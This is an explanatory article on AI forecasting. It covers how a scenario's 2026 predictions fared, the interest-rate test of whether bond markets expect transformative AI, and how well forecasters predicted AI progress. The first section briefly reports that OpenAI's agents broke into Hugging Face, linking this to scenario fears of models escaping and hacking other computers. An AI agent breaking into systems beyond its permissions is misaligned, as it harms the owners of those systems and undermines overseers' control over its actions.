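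From the start, FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the scenario's timeline forecast, expected AI to take about three times as long to surpass human programmers as the other forecasters did. The scenario's authors later stressed that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

Outside the laboratory, the scenario's account of 2026 was partly right. Young programmers seem to have fewer openings, though AI may not be the main reason. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face six months before January 2027, when researchers in the scenario first worry that a model could escape and hack other computers. No Chinese theft of a leading American model had become public by December 2026.

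### The interest-rate test

Bond investors bet their own money on the future. In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using bond prices to test whether investors expect AI to transform the world soon. The test uses real interest rates, what lenders earn after inflation.

People who expect to be ten times richer in 20 years have little reason to save and good reason to borrow. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save either. Both expectations leave less money to lend, so interest rates should rise. A standard formula for the real rate is

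r = ρ + δ + γ × g

Here ρ is how impatient people are, δ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills them, g is the growth of their consumption, and γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If γ is 1, one more percentage point of expected growth adds one point to the rate. Chow and his co-authors compared countries and found that real rates tended to be higher where forecasters expected faster growth.

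We can calculate the effect of an extreme change directly. Suppose there is a probability p that, before a bond matures, AI will make the repayment worthless to its owner, because she is dead or too rich to care. She will pay a fraction p less for the bond. If the bond matures in T years, its yearly return rises by −ln(1−p)/T. The table gives this rise in percentage points.

| Chance of an extreme change before the bond matures | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
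|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |

At the end of 2025, inflation-protected US government bonds paid roughly 2% above inflation over ten years and 2.5% over thirty. Investors clearly put the chance of an extreme change within ten years below 50%. A 10% chance within thirty years would be almost impossible to detect in these yields. The views of Karger's economists would also be almost impossible to detect, since a 14% chance of growth one percentage point faster adds only 0.14 points to the interest rate.

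*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) measures how American bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas growing belief in explosive growth or catastrophe would have raised them. In the paper's model, the fall means that investors either lowered their forecasts of consumption growth or came to think extreme outcomes less likely. But the study covers few releases, and other news moves bond prices in the same weeks. Yields could also fall because a new AI model was less impressive than investors had expected.

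American interest rates were high in late 2026, but that doesn't show that investors had come to expect a transformation. Ordinary rates include expected inflation and depend on what the central bank does to control it. Real rates can rise because governments borrow more, or because companies compete for money to build data centres. Five large technology companies spent about $448 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Karger and colleagues cite. A company may borrow for a data centre because it expects good profits, without expecting explosive growth.

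Bond markets could also stay calm if AI did superhuman science. Interest rates would stay about the same if investors thought AI would prove every famous conjecture without changing incomes. Rates could fall if people who feared for their jobs saved more, so a test based on interest rates could miss serious damage to livelihoods. Investors can also be slow to see a shock coming. American share prices reached a record on 19 February 2020, a few weeks before the lockdowns began.

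### Who was right, and about what?

Forecasters have often, but not always, underestimated AI's abilities. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for 2025 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking, the median forecast was 20 points too low. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to manage software tasks of 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A model came within 20 minutes of that before the survey closed.

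The same people are not necessarily too cautious about society. Altman foresaw much of the technical progress but wrongly expected disruption soon after GPT-4. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found that the technical forecasts in Kokotajlo's 2021 *What 2026 Looks Like* had held up, while most of the political and cultural ones had not. Nardo argues that people predicted AI's abilities well by extending steady trends, a method that often fails in politics.

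Economists know more about how firms and workers respond to new technology, but none of them has seen an economy in which machines do most tasks as well as people. Their underestimates of AI's abilities matter less to the forecasts for the rapid scenario, which assume those abilities. Those forecasts depend more on whether economists are right about adoption, and the slow response of pay and employment up to mid-2026 has so far supported their view.

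AI may eventually make better forecasts of this kind. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but it lists conditional questions as an unsolved challenge. An example is "What happens to jobs if AI advances rapidly?" Nobody can score the answers unless AI does advance rapidly. Even then, the first of Karger's growth forecasts can't be scored until 2030, because it covers the years to 2029.
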